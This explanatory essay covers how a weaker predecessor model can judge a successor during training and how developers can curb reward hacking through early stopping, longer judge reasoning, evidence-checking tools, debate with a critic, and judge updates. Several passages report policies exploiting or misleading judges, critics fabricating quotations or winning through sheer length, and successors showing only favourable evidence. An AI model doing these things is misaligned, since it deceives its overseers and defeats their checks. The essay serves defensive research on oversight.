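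A weaker predecessor can probably judge some of its successor's conduct but not all of it. It can check whether an email contradicts the known facts about a spreadsheet. But to tell whether the successor honestly reported the weaknesses of a long research project, the predecessor has to know what they were, and it may not if it can't recognize good research.

### Stopping early and thinking longer

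The simplest remedy is to stop training before the successor begins to exploit its judge. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, stopping at the peak would have avoided the later decline, but they could find the peak only because mathematics has an answer key, which conduct lacks. The first signs of hacking don't reliably show when to stop either. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, judges were accepting many more wrong answers before accuracy in training peaked. A developer would need people to rate sampled answers at intervals, and could stop when the judge's scores rose but their ratings didn't.

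Longer reasoning by the judge delays hacking. Liu and colleagues compared versions of their 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per answer. Hacking was worst in policies trained with the shortest reasoning, and policies trained with the longest scored best. But the policy that misled GPT-4.1 had also been trained with a judge that reasoned at length. Reasoning also took a lot of computing power, with as many machines running the judges as training the policies.

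### Tools and critics for the judge

A judge can do better if it checks evidence instead of relying on the successor's account. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate software through the screen, describes two ways to do this. In ProRe, the judge specifies checks, which an agent carries out in the live software. In SmartSnap, the agent that performs the task is also trained to collect evidence that it succeeded, so a smaller judge can check a few screenshots instead of a long record.

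With this kind of access, a predecessor could open the spreadsheet and see who had changed the figures, or discover that the successor had skipped half of a task. Independent checks are safer than evidence the successor selects, since a successor could learn to show only what looks good. Neither independent checks nor selected evidence helps much when the facts are clear and the question is whether a sentence would mislead the client.

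Another remedy uses the successor's own ability to find faults. In the debate method that Kenton and colleagues tested, the model being trained writes a solution as the generator, then argues as the critic that the solution is wrong. The weaker judge reads both and votes eight times. Each role's reward is its share of the votes, so if six favor the generator, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The model should get better at exposing convincing errors as it gets better at constructing them.

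| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy holds |

The gain in peak accuracy is modest, but the stability matters more to a developer who can't tell when to stop. The critic also partly made up for a weaker judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, adding a round in which the generator replied to the criticism brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge.

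The method needs careful design. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Even with a limit, critics facing the weakened judge often invented quotations from the solution. In preliminary tests, a frozen critic worked no better than having no critic. This is a problem for using the predecessor as the critic, since its ability to find errors would stay fixed while the successor improved. It would make more sense for the successor to criticize itself while the predecessor remains the judge.

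Kenton and colleagues also found that hacking emerged faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one. This is evidence against the usual practice of collecting pairwise preferences, although it comes from a single task. Their judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, and they warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to detect when no objective answer exists. Debate training also took more steps, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator.

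### Updating the judge

The last remedy is to retrain the judge on the successor's new answers, so that tricks that fool the judge stop working once someone has spotted them. According to the survey of screen-operating agents, the WebRL system does this by training its reward model on the policy's recent attempts. The survey still lists keeping a judge reliable under sustained training as an open problem.

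There is some evidence that retraining can close particular loopholes. AdvJudge-Zero, a study Wang describes, searched for short strings of text that reversed judges' verdicts. Training a judge to resist these strings removed sudden jumps in how often it accepted wrong answers during GRPO. Fluent solutions with one wrong sum are harder to guard against because they look like correct ones. Wang also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that more accurate mathematics checkers were still open to hacking, especially after fine-tuning.

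An updated judge can also look more accurate than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports adjusting a judge's instructions until it exactly matched human labels in 80% of cases on a small sample of software projects. On the full set, it matched them in only 51.9%. Developers should therefore test an updated judge on cases they did not use to update it.

For a developer who wants to preserve the predecessor's conduct, the greater risk is that an updated judge stops applying the predecessor's standard. Suppose each update changes 2% of the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of cases, and different verdicts each time. After ten updates, the judge would disagree with the original predecessor on a fifth of the cases, even though each version agreed with the previous one on 98% of them. The drift could also favor the successor, for instance if the developer used the successor's explanations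 to label the judge's new training examples.

The developer can limit this by keeping a frozen copy of the predecessor and comparing every updated judge with it, rather than with the previous version. Where the two disagree, people can decide whether the update corrected an error or changed the standard. It may be safer still to leave the predecessor unchanged and train a separate model to detect attempts to mislead it. The developer can then update the detector whenever new tricks appear, without changing the predecessor's standard for an honest email.
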